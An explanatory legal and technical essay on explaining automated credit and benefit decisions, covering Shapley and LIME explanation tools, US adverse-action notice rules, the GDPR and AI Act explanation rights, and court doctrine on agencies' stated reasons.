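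A rule that the Bureau published in April 2026 made a larger change to discrimination law by removing the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a practice that looked neutral could be unlawful because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The change took effect on July 21, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Rule Summaries*. The rule kept the duty to send notices and the ban on disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic. If ownership of the old phone correlates with ethnic origin, the applicant can no longer use Regulation B's effects test to challenge the use of phones in scoring. The notice still helps against disparate treatment, which Shanklin and colleagues identify as its main target, because a lender that used ethnic origin itself would have to disclose this or lie.

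### A bank's procedure for complex models

Nair and colleagues designed their Wells Fargo procedure for models in which factors interact. The lender compares the refused applicant with an approved reference applicant and reports the factors with the largest Shapley values.

They demonstrated the method on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers, with ten features whose distributions came from real credit bureau data. A neural network estimated each applicant's risk of default within 18 months, and the hypothetical bank refused anyone whose risk was above 25 percent. The reference applicant had the 75th percentile value for every feature and a default risk of 1.6 percent. The table shows how the method divided the difference between this applicant and each of two refused applicants. The units are log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of no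 default.

| Factor | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Late payment | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

The reasons look clear partly because Nair and colleagues first combined the ten features into five factors. Before that, three of the four largest contributions for the riskier applicant came from different measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have listed late payment three times.

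The distance to the reference causes a less visible problem. The approval line, a risk of 25 percent, corresponds to log-odds of −1.10. The applicant with 29.4 percent risk scored −0.88, so she missed approval by only 0.22. The reference applicant scored −4.12, so the method divided up a difference of 3.24, about 93 percent of which lay beyond the approval line. Her notice would begin with the length of her credit history, which she can change only by waiting, even though her inquiries contributed 1.17, more than five times the reduction she needed. Contributions are averages, so fewer inquiries alone would probably, but not certainly, have secured approval. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference near the approval line, which would largely avoid the problem.

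Nair and colleagues also argue that lenders should constrain the model itself. They constrained their network so that, for example, more late payments or inquiries could never lower an applicant's estimated risk. This did not reduce accuracy. The constrained network scored 0.797 on new data and an unconstrained one scored 0.787, on a standard measure where 0.5 is no better than chance.

This constraint is valuable because a notice need not state whether a higher or lower value of a factor would have helped the applicant. Someone who reads "number of inquiries" will assume that fewer would have been better, and in the constrained network she would be right. But the researchers did not constrain balances. The riskier applicant had much more total debt than the reference applicant, and this slightly lowered her estimated risk. If a model treats debt this way, an applicant whose notice lists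 "total balance" can't safely assume that paying off debt will help her.

Nair and colleagues also recommend that scores change smoothly. Decision trees divide applicants into groups and give everyone in a group the same score, so two nearly identical people on either side of a boundary can receive very different scores. Nair and colleagues see no way for a lender to explain such a difference to an applicant. They concede that the jumps may be small in models that combine many trees, which lenders who use trees would normally choose.

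### When two factors matter only together

A Shapley calculation divides joint effects fairly between factors, but Shanklin and colleagues question whether the factors with the largest shares are the "principal reasons" under the law. They imagine an applicant with a short credit history, high use of her available credit, some late payments and several inquiries. The short history and high credit use raise her log-odds of default by 4, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in her file.

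| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk score if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The Shapley method splits the 4 points equally, so a notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. It would omit two factors, even though correcting either one alone would help her more than correcting any other. If the credit bureau had misreported her credit use, the notice would give her no reason to check that entry, although correcting it would remove the entire joint penalty.

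Ranking the factors by the right-hand column also works badly. A two-reason notice would then list the short history and the high credit use, and correcting both would lower her score by only 4, because correcting either one already removes the penalty. Correcting late payments and inquiries would lower it by 5.5. The best pair is late payments and one of the joint factors, which would lower it by 7, but neither ranking produces that pair.

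Shanklin and colleagues add a case in which ranking by individual corrections fails completely. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is adverse, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking gives neither factor any credit for it, even if the penalty is the main cause of the refusal. The Shapley method again splits the penalty equally, so a penalty of 4 gives each factor 2. These are the same shares as in the first example, even though the applicant must now correct both factors instead of only one.

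They conclude that the law does not settle which ranking to use. It bans omitting a principal reason but does not specify what makes a reason principal. The apportioning method avoids counting the same effect twice, while the educational purpose of the notice favours pointing out errors and changes that would make a large difference. A lender could avoid the problem in this small example by listing all four factors, but with hundreds of features, some will always fall below the cut-off. A lender could also write that two factors had counted jointly, which would give the applicant more information than either ranking, but the comments do not require it.

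### How well commercial tools identify the reasons

Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools in a study with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. They used credit bureau records of more than 600,000 Americans who had applied for a credit card in late 2011 or early 2012. Their models predicted serious repayment trouble within two years. Two small models, a logistic regression and a simple neural network, used 44 features. Two large models, a bigger neural network and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used 652.

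The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose predicted risk exceeded 10 percent, treated them as refused, and asked for the four features that had contributed most to each refusal. Five companies that sell explanation tools supplied answers, and the researchers added four sets of answers from freely available versions of SHAP and LIME.

Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. For each refused applicant, they found another person whose values on the four listed features were as close as possible, and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it often did, something other than the four features must have mattered. They also changed the four features in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted risk fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four features chosen at random.

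| Source of the four features | Similar people approved, large models | Similar people approved, logistic regression | Applicants approved after the change, large models | Applicants approved after the change, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest adverse contributions | 4% | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Random choice | 33% | 27% | 2% | 2% |

For the large models, the SHAP tools that selected the largest adverse contributions did far better than chance, while LIME did only a little better than chance. LIME compared more favorably with these SHAP tools on the logistic regression, and outperformed them on the second test. Blattner and Spiess suggest that LIME's straight-line approximation suits a simple model better.

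How a lender uses SHAP also matters. Two sets of answers ranked features by the size of their contributions, regardless of whether they helped or hurt the applicant. Such a ranking can include features that helped her, which cannot be reasons for refusing her. These two sets did worse on the large models, and for one of them 24 percent of similar people were approved.

In the test with similar people, two applicants who match on four features will usually resemble each other on related ones too, so a tool could pass by listing stand-ins for the features the model relied on. To check for this, Blattner and Spiess also changed the four features most closely correlated with those on each list. On the large models, changing the features listed by the better SHAP tools always reduced risk by more than changing the correlated ones. For LIME, this was true in only 56 percent of comparisons.

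These results are encouraging for lenders that want to use complex models, but they show only that some tools are better than others and better than chance. The law requires lenders to disclose the actual principal reasons for a refusal. The researchers did not know what these were, so they could not determine how often a tool found them. Even with the better SHAP tools, changing the four features led to approval for just 13 percent of applicants, which shows that four features seldom account for a whole refusal when a model has hundreds. It does not show that the lists were wrong, because the low rate may reflect how far many applicants were from the threshold and how little weight each of the 652 features carried.

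### Agreement between tools and between models

Two competent tools can give the same applicant different reasons. Pairs of the better SHAP tools shared an average of 1.8 of their four features on the large models and 2.4 on the logistic regression. Pairs of LIME tools shared an average of 0.3 on the large models.

Blattner and Spiess's figures only partly support their claim that most of the disagreement between good tools disappears when one allows for related features. When they sorted the features into 14 categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, agreement between the better SHAP tools on the large models rose from 1.8 to 2.3 out of four. It reached 3.1 with four broad categories of loan product, but with so few categories even the LIME tools agreed on 2.4. The 14 categories are closer to what a lender would write in a notice, and with those the tools still differed on nearly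 half of the reasons.

The reasons depended even more on the model. When the researchers applied the same kind of SHAP tool to the two large models, only 30 percent of the listed features were the same for a given applicant, although the models were about equally accurate. The two lists can both be correct, because models can reach similar predictions from different features and Regulation B requires a lender to give the factors that its own system scored. A notice from one bank may therefore be a poor guide to satisfying another.

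### From an accurate list to a useful notice

Blattner and Spiess also asked companies for a set of changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, although the law does not require this information. For the logistic regression, the companies proposed eight changes on average, which led to approval for 80 percent of applicants. For XGBoost, they proposed 62 changes on average and succeeded for 36 percent. One tool reached 98 percent but proposed an average of 235 changes per applicant. On average, at least a quarter of the proposed changes were larger than any one-year change in the data.

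For about a third of applicants, the proposed changes did not include any of the four features that the same company had listed as reasons for the refusal. So lenders can't assume that an accurate notice will also serve the educational purpose Congress intended. One difficulty is that a single action can change several features at once. An applicant who pays off her credit cards with a personal loan improves one part of her record and worsens another, so the benefit may be much smaller than the tool predicts.

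A lender has to translate technical features into ordinary language before an applicant sees any reasons. Most lenders use standard phrases known as reason codes, and Regulation B has sample forms whose checklist includes "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Blattner and Spiess explain that lenders like such broad phrases because they reduce legal uncertainty and reveal little about how the lender assesses risk. The study could not test this step, because the credit bureau required the researchers to conceal the names of some features from the companies.

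A lender can easily make an accurate result inaccurate when it fills in the form. Under the official commentary on the sample forms, which BankersOnline reproduces, a lender does not meet its duty by ticking the closest item on the list if the factor it actually used is missing. If a bank's tool had correctly identified the applicant's phone as a factor, the bank would have to add the phone to the form.

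## What does European law accept as a meaningful explanation?

A bank in the European Union that refused the phone applicant might have to satisfy three laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data; the Artificial Intelligence Act; and a 2023 directive on consumer credit. All three describe the explanation in general words such as "meaningful" and "clear", and the bank would have no official checklist of reasons to fill in. Judges have supplied most of the detail, chiefly in a dispute about a €10-a-month phone contract.

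### The right in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she has explicitly consented. When the company relies on the contract or on her consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision.

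Article 15(1)(h) lets a person ask a company whether it makes such decisions about her. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and tell her what the processing means for her and what consequences to expect. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to supply the same information without being asked. The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, a paragraph of the preamble, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

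Scholars argued for years about whether these provisions amounted to a right to an explanation. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) cites Goodman and Flaxman, who thought they did, and Wachter and colleagues, who disagreed. Sceptics could point out that the legislature left the word "explanation" out of the binding articles. Article 13 also requires the information when the company collects the data, before any decision exists, which suggests it means a general description of the system. On the other side, a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know why the company made it. Other critics doubted that a right to an explanation would achieve much even if it existed. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that the word "solely" excludes many decisions, because an employee often takes part.

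National courts did not require much detail. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required a company to disclose only the overall weights of its factors, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view. The phone applicant could have learned from such a disclosure how the bank's model treats applicants in general, but not what decided her own case.

### When a score counts as a decision

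The word "solely" was particularly hard to apply when one company calculated a score and another acted on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, addressed this in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness for lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its clients made the decisions.

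If SCHUFA had succeeded in arguing that it had decided nothing, the loan applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA would not have owed her one, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU avoided this result by holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA's score met this test because the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

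Besides extending the duty to inform, the judges read Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone objects, so a scoring company in this position needs one of the three exceptions to operate at all. But the ruling depends on how lenders behave, and according to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's description of their practice. If a lender could show that its staff often approved people with low scores, a court might decide that the score was only one piece of evidence.

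The phone applicant's bank runs its own model. If the model refuses her without human involvement, Article 22 covers the refusal directly. If an employee approves whatever the model recommends, the reasoning in the SCHUFA case suggests the same result, although that case involved two separate companies.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the CJEU set out in detail for the first time what a company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract at €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had rated her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to explain the logic of its rating. The company went to court and argued that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told her.

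The company lost in October 2019, when the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not work out from what the company had told her how it had arrived at her score. The company had told her, among other things, that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The ruling was final, but when CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce it, the city replied that the company had already done enough, although the company had disclosed nothing further since the ruling. She then sued the city, and the Vienna Administrative Court needed to decide what information the company had to give her.

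That court appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when everyone in an age band gets the same points.

The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the company would have to add a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

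The Vienna court had good reason to want this check. The information that the company gave CK, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, but the rating that the phone operator received implied that she could not afford €10 a month. At least one of the two did not describe what had happened. The court reasoned that if she could not verify the information, any company could supply false information and the right would be worthless. It asked the CJEU whether information is "meaningful" only if the recipient can determine that the decision was based on it.

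### What the Court required

The CJEU first examined the wording of Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. Different language versions describe the information as useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and the court decided that all these meanings apply together. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles". The court then considered the right's purpose, which is to let people contest automated decisions. People cannot do this properly if they do not understand the reasons for a decision. The court concluded that the article gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result, which settled the long dispute about whether the right exists.

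The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result, even if the system is complex. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data the company used.

A complex formula does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A printout of a neural network's weights would fail for the same reason, even though it would describe the model accurately and completely. This does not mean that a company may never disclose a formula, or that the expert's list was wrong, since the judges did not review each item on it. A lender with the earlier two-factor model might satisfy the judges by writing that it subtracts twice the applicant's debt from her income and requires a result of at least 30.

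The judgment does suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data "would have led to a different result". Such an explanation resembles the counterfactual explanations described earlier, and a company could produce it without revealing its formula.

But a company could comply with a narrow reading of this suggestion and still hide the main factor. The phone applicant's income barely affects her score, but a very large increase might still get her approved. A letter that named only that increase would give a correct counterfactual without mentioning her phone. The judgment refers to variation in the data "taken into account", which supports a broader reading that includes the phone. The judges did not say whether a company must report the effect of every item or may choose among them.

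They also dealt with the contradiction in CK's case. If the contradiction arose because the company had never given her the profile it sent to the phone operator, she could obtain that profile through her right of access. If the company's "equal weighting" produced a different result from the real profiling, it had to explain the difference and how it had reached the real result; describing some other calculation, however clearly, would not be enough.

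The judges' answer to the Vienna court's question about verification was less helpful to CK. They pointed out that a separate part of Article 15 already lets people check whether a company's data about them are correct. CK could use it to check her address, but not whether the company had described its method truthfully. The final answer requires the company to explain the method it actually applied, but not to give the recipient enough information to test that explanation.

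### Who weighs a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if disclosure would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that a country may not decide the matter in advance with such a rule. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides whether she may see all or part of it. The company may not use the secret as a reason to tell her nothing. The same procedure applies if the explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

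This procedure gives the disputed material to someone who could compare it with the explanation the applicant received. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority should make that comparison. The judgment gives the authority only the task of weighing interests, but the GDPR separately lets data protection authorities demand all the information they need for their work. An authority that doubted the company's account could therefore investigate it.

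### The Austrian courts apply the ruling

In May 2025, Austria's Federal Administrative Court applied the new standard in separate proceedings against a credit agency. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the agency had answered a request for information in 2018 with three pages and denied that it made automated decisions. The court held that the agency's scoring was an automated decision when other companies relied substantially on the scores. It ordered the agency to explain, within four weeks, the procedure and principles it had actually applied.

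The agency had also claimed a trade secret, but it did not specify which information was secret and did not submit it to the court despite repeated requests. The proceedings also revealed that the agency had sent companies a score of 2.02 for the complainant in 2016 and 2018, meaning "very good creditworthiness", although it had earlier indicated that it held no specific scores for the complainant. As in CK's case, a person who had only the agency's first answer could not have known that it was wrong.

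In June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that a general statistic does not become a person's personal data merely because a credit bureau used it to calculate his score. A man had asked a bureau for the statistical values it used to calculate his score. He said these values were linked to his age and place of residence. PPC Land reports that a lower court had ordered the bureau to disclose them as his personal data, but the Supreme Administrative Court overturned that part of the ruling. The score itself is personal data because it is a statement about him.

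This decision concerned access to data, not explanations. The court expressly left open whether a bureau must disclose such values under Article 15(1)(h), a question raised in parallel proceedings. The distinction matters for any model that compares people with groups. Suppose a bureau lowers a woman's score because people in her postcode often repay late. The postcode's late-payment rate is not her personal data, but it is hard to see how the bureau could explain its procedure truthfully without mentioning that it used such a rate.

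German judges have also moved towards explanations of individual results. According to PPC Land, a court in Wiesbaden ordered SCHUFA to disclose the individual factors behind a score of 85.96 percent. This is more detailed than the overall weights that the Amsterdam court had accepted.

### Article 86 of the AI Act, phrase by phrase

The AI Act adds a right that does not depend on the decision being fully automated. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by the Austrian social affairs ministry, reports that the European Parliament added this right late in the negotiations and that neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained anything similar. It describes the right as the only individual right in the strict sense in an Act that otherwise mostly regulates products. The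 wording below is the official text, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*.

"Any affected person" may ask for an explanation if the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way, and if she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The words "they consider" mean that she need not prove the harm first.

**"From the deployer"** identifies who owes the explanation. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as the bank or employer, not the company that built it. This helps the applicant, who knows whom to ask. But a bank that bought its model may not know much about how the model works. The same difficulty arose between SCHUFA and its clients.

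Article 86 covers only decisions that a deployer makes **"on the basis of the output"** of a high-risk system, and only if Annex III of the Act lists that kind of system. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants, decide school and university admissions, or determine who receives public benefits. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 also excludes safety components of critical infrastructure, which are listed in point 2 of Annex III.

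The phrase "on the basis of" is broader than "solely". Recital 171 refers to decisions that rest mainly on the output. Wendehorst and Dorffner go further and argue that "on the basis of" must cover any use that could substantially influence the result, because Article 86 would otherwise add almost nothing to the GDPR after the SCHUFA judgment. They don't think the legislature can have intended that. Their reading favours applicants, but it is hard to reconcile with the word "mainly" in the recital.

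A provider can take a system out of the high-risk category if it does not materially influence decisions and meets other conditions. Wendehorst and Dorffner accept that Article 86 does not cover such a system. They would not exempt a bank because it claimed to have used a high-risk system only in a minor way, since the applicant would then depend on the bank's own account of how it used the system.

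The deployer must first explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure." For the phone applicant, this would include whether the model refused her by itself or made a recommendation to an employee, and what happened next.

The second phrase, **"the main elements of the decision taken"**, covers the whole decision and not only the model's output, so it could include the threshold, the bank's lending policy and the employee's own reasons. An explanation of the score alone would omit these. But the text does not define a main element, and a bank might argue that "your score was below our limit" is one.

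The right does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with it, exempts a use of AI or restricts the duty to explain. It also does not apply to the extent that EU law provides the same right elsewhere.

### Has Article 86 started to apply?

It is unclear whether the right in Article 86 is in force. Most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Shortly before that date, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the systems listed in Annex III, it moved sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone.

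On a literal reading, then, the right to an explanation has applied since August 2026, sixteen months before the main rules for the systems it covers. Before the amendment, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave August 2026 as the starting date. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* states that the amendment does not change the date of obligations it does not specifically address, though this general statement does not mention Article 86.

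One argument for a later date is that Article 86 covers only "high-risk" systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk, in section 1 of Chapter III, do not yet apply to them. A counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which a reader can consult without the classification rules.

The second argument is harder to answer. It relies on Article 111(2), which the European Parliament and Council rewrote in the same amendment. Under this article, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in use before Chapter III's starting date only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date on. Every system a bank uses today will have been in use before December 2027. A bank could therefore claim that Article 86 does not bind it yet, and that even after 2027 it will not have to explain the decisions of an old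 model it leaves unchanged. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by August 2030 in any case.

An applicant could reply that the provision exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and that answering her letter requires no redesign. That reading of its purpose is reasonable, but the text refers to the whole Act and expressly excepts only the ban on certain AI practices, so the question is unsettled.

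Even if Article 86 already applies, many people will not know that they can use it. Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make decisions about them, but that duty is among the postponed provisions.

### Consumer credit has its own rule

For most consumer loans, the uncertainty about Article 86 may not matter much. Article 18(8) of Directive 2023/2225, the Consumer Credit Directive, entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the lender's assessment of their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision. Member states must apply the national laws implementing the directive from 20 November 2026.

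Górski points out that the directive has a lower threshold than the GDPR, because the assessment need only "involve" automated processing. The table compares how the three texts would treat the phone applicant, depending on how her bank uses its score. It omits the starting date of Article 86 and the rule that Article 86 gives way to other EU law.

| What happens at the bank | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive |
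|---|---|---|---|
| The model refuses her automatically | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An employee almost always follows the score | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| An employee weighs the score with other evidence | Probably not covered | Covered if the score could substantially affect the result, on Wendehorst and Dorffner's reading | Covered |

Górski argues that the directive displaces Article 86 for credit altogether, because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not otherwise provide the right. The argument is persuasive for an ordinary consumer loan. But the words "to the extent" in Article 86 allow for partial displacement, and the directive protects only consumers. A sole trader seeking a business loan would fall outside it, although a system that scored her would still be on the AI Act's list. The GDPR can displace Article 86 for the same reason. The European Consumer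 Organisation (BEUC) accepts in a footnote to *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right does.

Article 86 therefore matters most outside consumer credit, when a human makes the final decision but relies on a score. Examples are a recruiter who works from a ranked list of candidates and an official who checks benefit claims that a system has flagged. (Officials may also have to give reasons under national administrative law.)

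The directive also limits what a lender may consider. Article 18(3) requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant and accurate information on income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and this information must be necessary and proportionate. A bank would find it difficult to show that the model of someone's phone meets these requirements. An honest explanation to the applicant in the phone example could therefore reveal that the bank had broken the law, whereas in the United States the notice would mainly show her an odd but possibly lawful reason.

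It is still unclear what the lender must write. Górski lists what "logic" could mean, from the bare fact that the lender used an AI system to a mathematical account of how the model turned the applicant's data into a score. He would use the GDPR to interpret the directive because their wording is so similar. The ruling in CK's case would then apply to lenders under the directive too. Górski wants more than this, since he thinks consumers need a justification of the decision.

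### What BEUC wants from the guidelines

BEUC fears that without official guidelines Article 86 will become a formality. It proposes that deployers explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and that a deployer who thinks it owes no explanation must give reasons for refusing within a short, fixed time. It also wants a two-step procedure in which a person first asks for an explanation and then, if the answer points to a breach, complains to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. If guidelines prove insufficient, it would consider changing the law.

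The proposal to require reasons for refusals would address a real weakness, because deployers now have many grounds for claiming that Article 86 does not apply to them. The two-step procedure may achieve less. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt how far the right to complain to the authority should count as a remedy, and most of the duties that such a complaint might cite will not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027.

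BEUC also argues that the CJEU's ruling for CK should determine what "meaningful" means in Article 86, since the GDPR and the AI Act both use the word and both aim to help people exercise their rights. That argument is sound. BEUC then concludes that an explanation must let a consumer detect breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. This conclusion is ambitious, because Article 86 mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and a deployer could describe both fully without discussing how the provider tested its data.

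### Must the explanation be true of the model?

None of the three texts describes the explanation with a word like "faithful" or "accurate". The strongest requirement comes from the CJEU's phrase "actually applied". Under it, the bank could not send the phone applicant the letter about her two defaults, because the defaults played almost no part in the procedure it applied. European data protection law and American credit law lead to the same result here.

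The American and European rules differ in what a true explanation must contain. The American rule requires a lender to give the principal reasons for the particular refusal. A European bank must explain its procedure and principles so that the applicant can understand which of her data it used. If her phone decided the outcome, the bank could truthfully write that it had considered her income, payment record and phone. She would learn that it used her phone, but not that the phone was decisive. The better reading is that the bank must tell her this, because the right also covers an explanation of "the result of that decision" and because she could not otherwise contest the decision effectively. This requirement is not explicit in the judgment.

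The AI Act has no equivalent of "actually applied". A bank could accurately describe the model's role as producing a score that an employee then considered, and give the two defaults as a main element of the decision. If the employee did consider the defaults, the letter might comply with Article 86 without mentioning the phone. But if the employee simply followed the score, the letter would misstate the elements of "the decision taken", and a court would have good grounds to reject it. The Consumer Credit Directive is closer to the GDPR. It requires a lender to explain how the automated processing affected the decision, and a lender that conceals what drove the score has not done so.

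Even the strongest wording does not settle how accurate a short explanation must be. Two banks that ran SHAP on the same model with different comparison groups could give the same applicant different main reasons, and both could claim to describe the procedure they had actually applied. The CJEU gave national courts no rule for choosing a comparison group, no measure of error and no test for when a simplified explanation becomes false.

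## When do courts accept the reasons a public body gives?

Ministers, regulators and benefit offices had to give reasons for many of their decisions long before any of them used a model. Courts reviewing those decisions had to decide how true a stated reason must be, and had to deal with reasons that were thin, late or invented. Courts now apply much the same rules to decisions made with algorithms.

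The Supreme Court of Canada explained the purpose of reasons in *Vavilov*, its leading 2019 judgment on the review of official decisions. Reasons show the people affected that the official considered their arguments, and they let a court see how the official reached the result. Writing them also makes officials examine their own thinking more carefully. The losing party also needs reasons to decide whether to appeal, as the English case about the accused doctor showed.

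An explanation that software produces from a model's score could help the person affected and the court. It can improve the official's thinking only if the official has to read it and agree with it before the decision goes out.

### The grounds given at the time

According to *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* (2025), someone who called a US agency's regulation arbitrary in 1946 had to show that no plausible set of facts could support it. Today the agency must show that it had a reasoned basis when it acted, so courts do not accept even a good reason if its lawyers only thought of it later.

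This rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). The managers of a utility holding company had bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering plans to reorganise the company. Other preferred shareholders could exchange their shares for stock in the new company, but the Commission allowed the managers only what they had paid, plus 4 percent interest. It found no dishonesty but believed the courts had already established a rule against such purchases.

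The courts had established no such rule. The Commission then defended its order with a better argument, based on its long experience with the power managers have over a reorganisation. The judges agreed that Congress had given the Commission broad powers to prevent abuses. But the Commission had not relied on its experience when it made the order, and the judges held that they must assess an order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based".

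Appeal courts are more lenient with lower courts than with agencies. They will uphold a correct result even if the lower court gave the wrong reason, because sending the case back would waste time. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* adds that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds that Congress never stated. The *Chenery* judgment treats agencies differently because Congress entrusted certain choices to them, and a court that supplied a missing reason would be making the agency's choice for it.

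Justice Black objected in dissent that the majority was sending the case back only for the Commission to revise its wording. He was partly right, since the Commission made the same order again with fuller reasons, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1947.

In *State Farm* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule to car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had cancelled a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Manufacturers planned to install belts that drivers could detach, and the agency doubted that these would save many lives. That was a possible reason to stop accepting detachable belts, but it did not explain why the agency also dropped airbags, which it still considered effective. The agency did not discuss requiring airbags alone in its published statement. Lawyers later suggested reasons, such as the difficulty of fitting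 airbags in small cars, but the judges refused to consider them.

The judges also required a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". The agency could not simply write that the benefits of the belts were subject to "substantial uncertainty". It had to discuss the evidence it had and explain why the uncertainty justified cancelling the rule. A benefits office that writes only "your claim received a high risk score" has a similar problem, because it has not connected the score to the conditions for receiving the benefit.

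### A reason that was not the real one

In *Department of Commerce v. New York*, the government gave a reason that was adequate on its face but apparently untrue. The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were American citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2019) found this decision reasonable and reasonably explained, and would have upheld it if the Secretary's memorandum had been the only evidence. The Secretary had compared ways of collecting the data, considered the Census Bureau's prediction that the question would reduce responses from noncitizen households by 5.1 percent, and explained why he found that prediction inconclusive.

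But the government had also handed over more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. They showed that the Secretary had begun working on the question about a week after he took office, with no mention of voting rights. His policy director did not know why he wanted the question but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office to make the request, though neither enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after the Secretary himself had contacted the Attorney General.

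The majority concluded that his only stated reason "seems to have been contrived". It returned the decision to the department because agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The government then dropped the question.

The ruling is narrow. A court normally looks only at the agency's explanation and its official record. It may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones, and it may investigate what officials were thinking only after a strong showing of bad faith. Even so, Justice Thomas objected in a partial dissent that the Court had never before invalidated an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason, and he feared endless disputes about motive.

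Suppose a benefits office stops a man's payments after a model gives him a high fraud score, based mainly on his phone. The office's letter cites a bank account he failed to declare. If an official had considered the account and thought it justified stopping the payments, the phone would be an additional, unstated reason, and a court might well accept the letter. If nobody had looked at the account until someone needed a reason for the letter, the case would resemble the census case. A judge could not tell from the letter's wording which had happened, as with the loan applicant's letter about her defaults.

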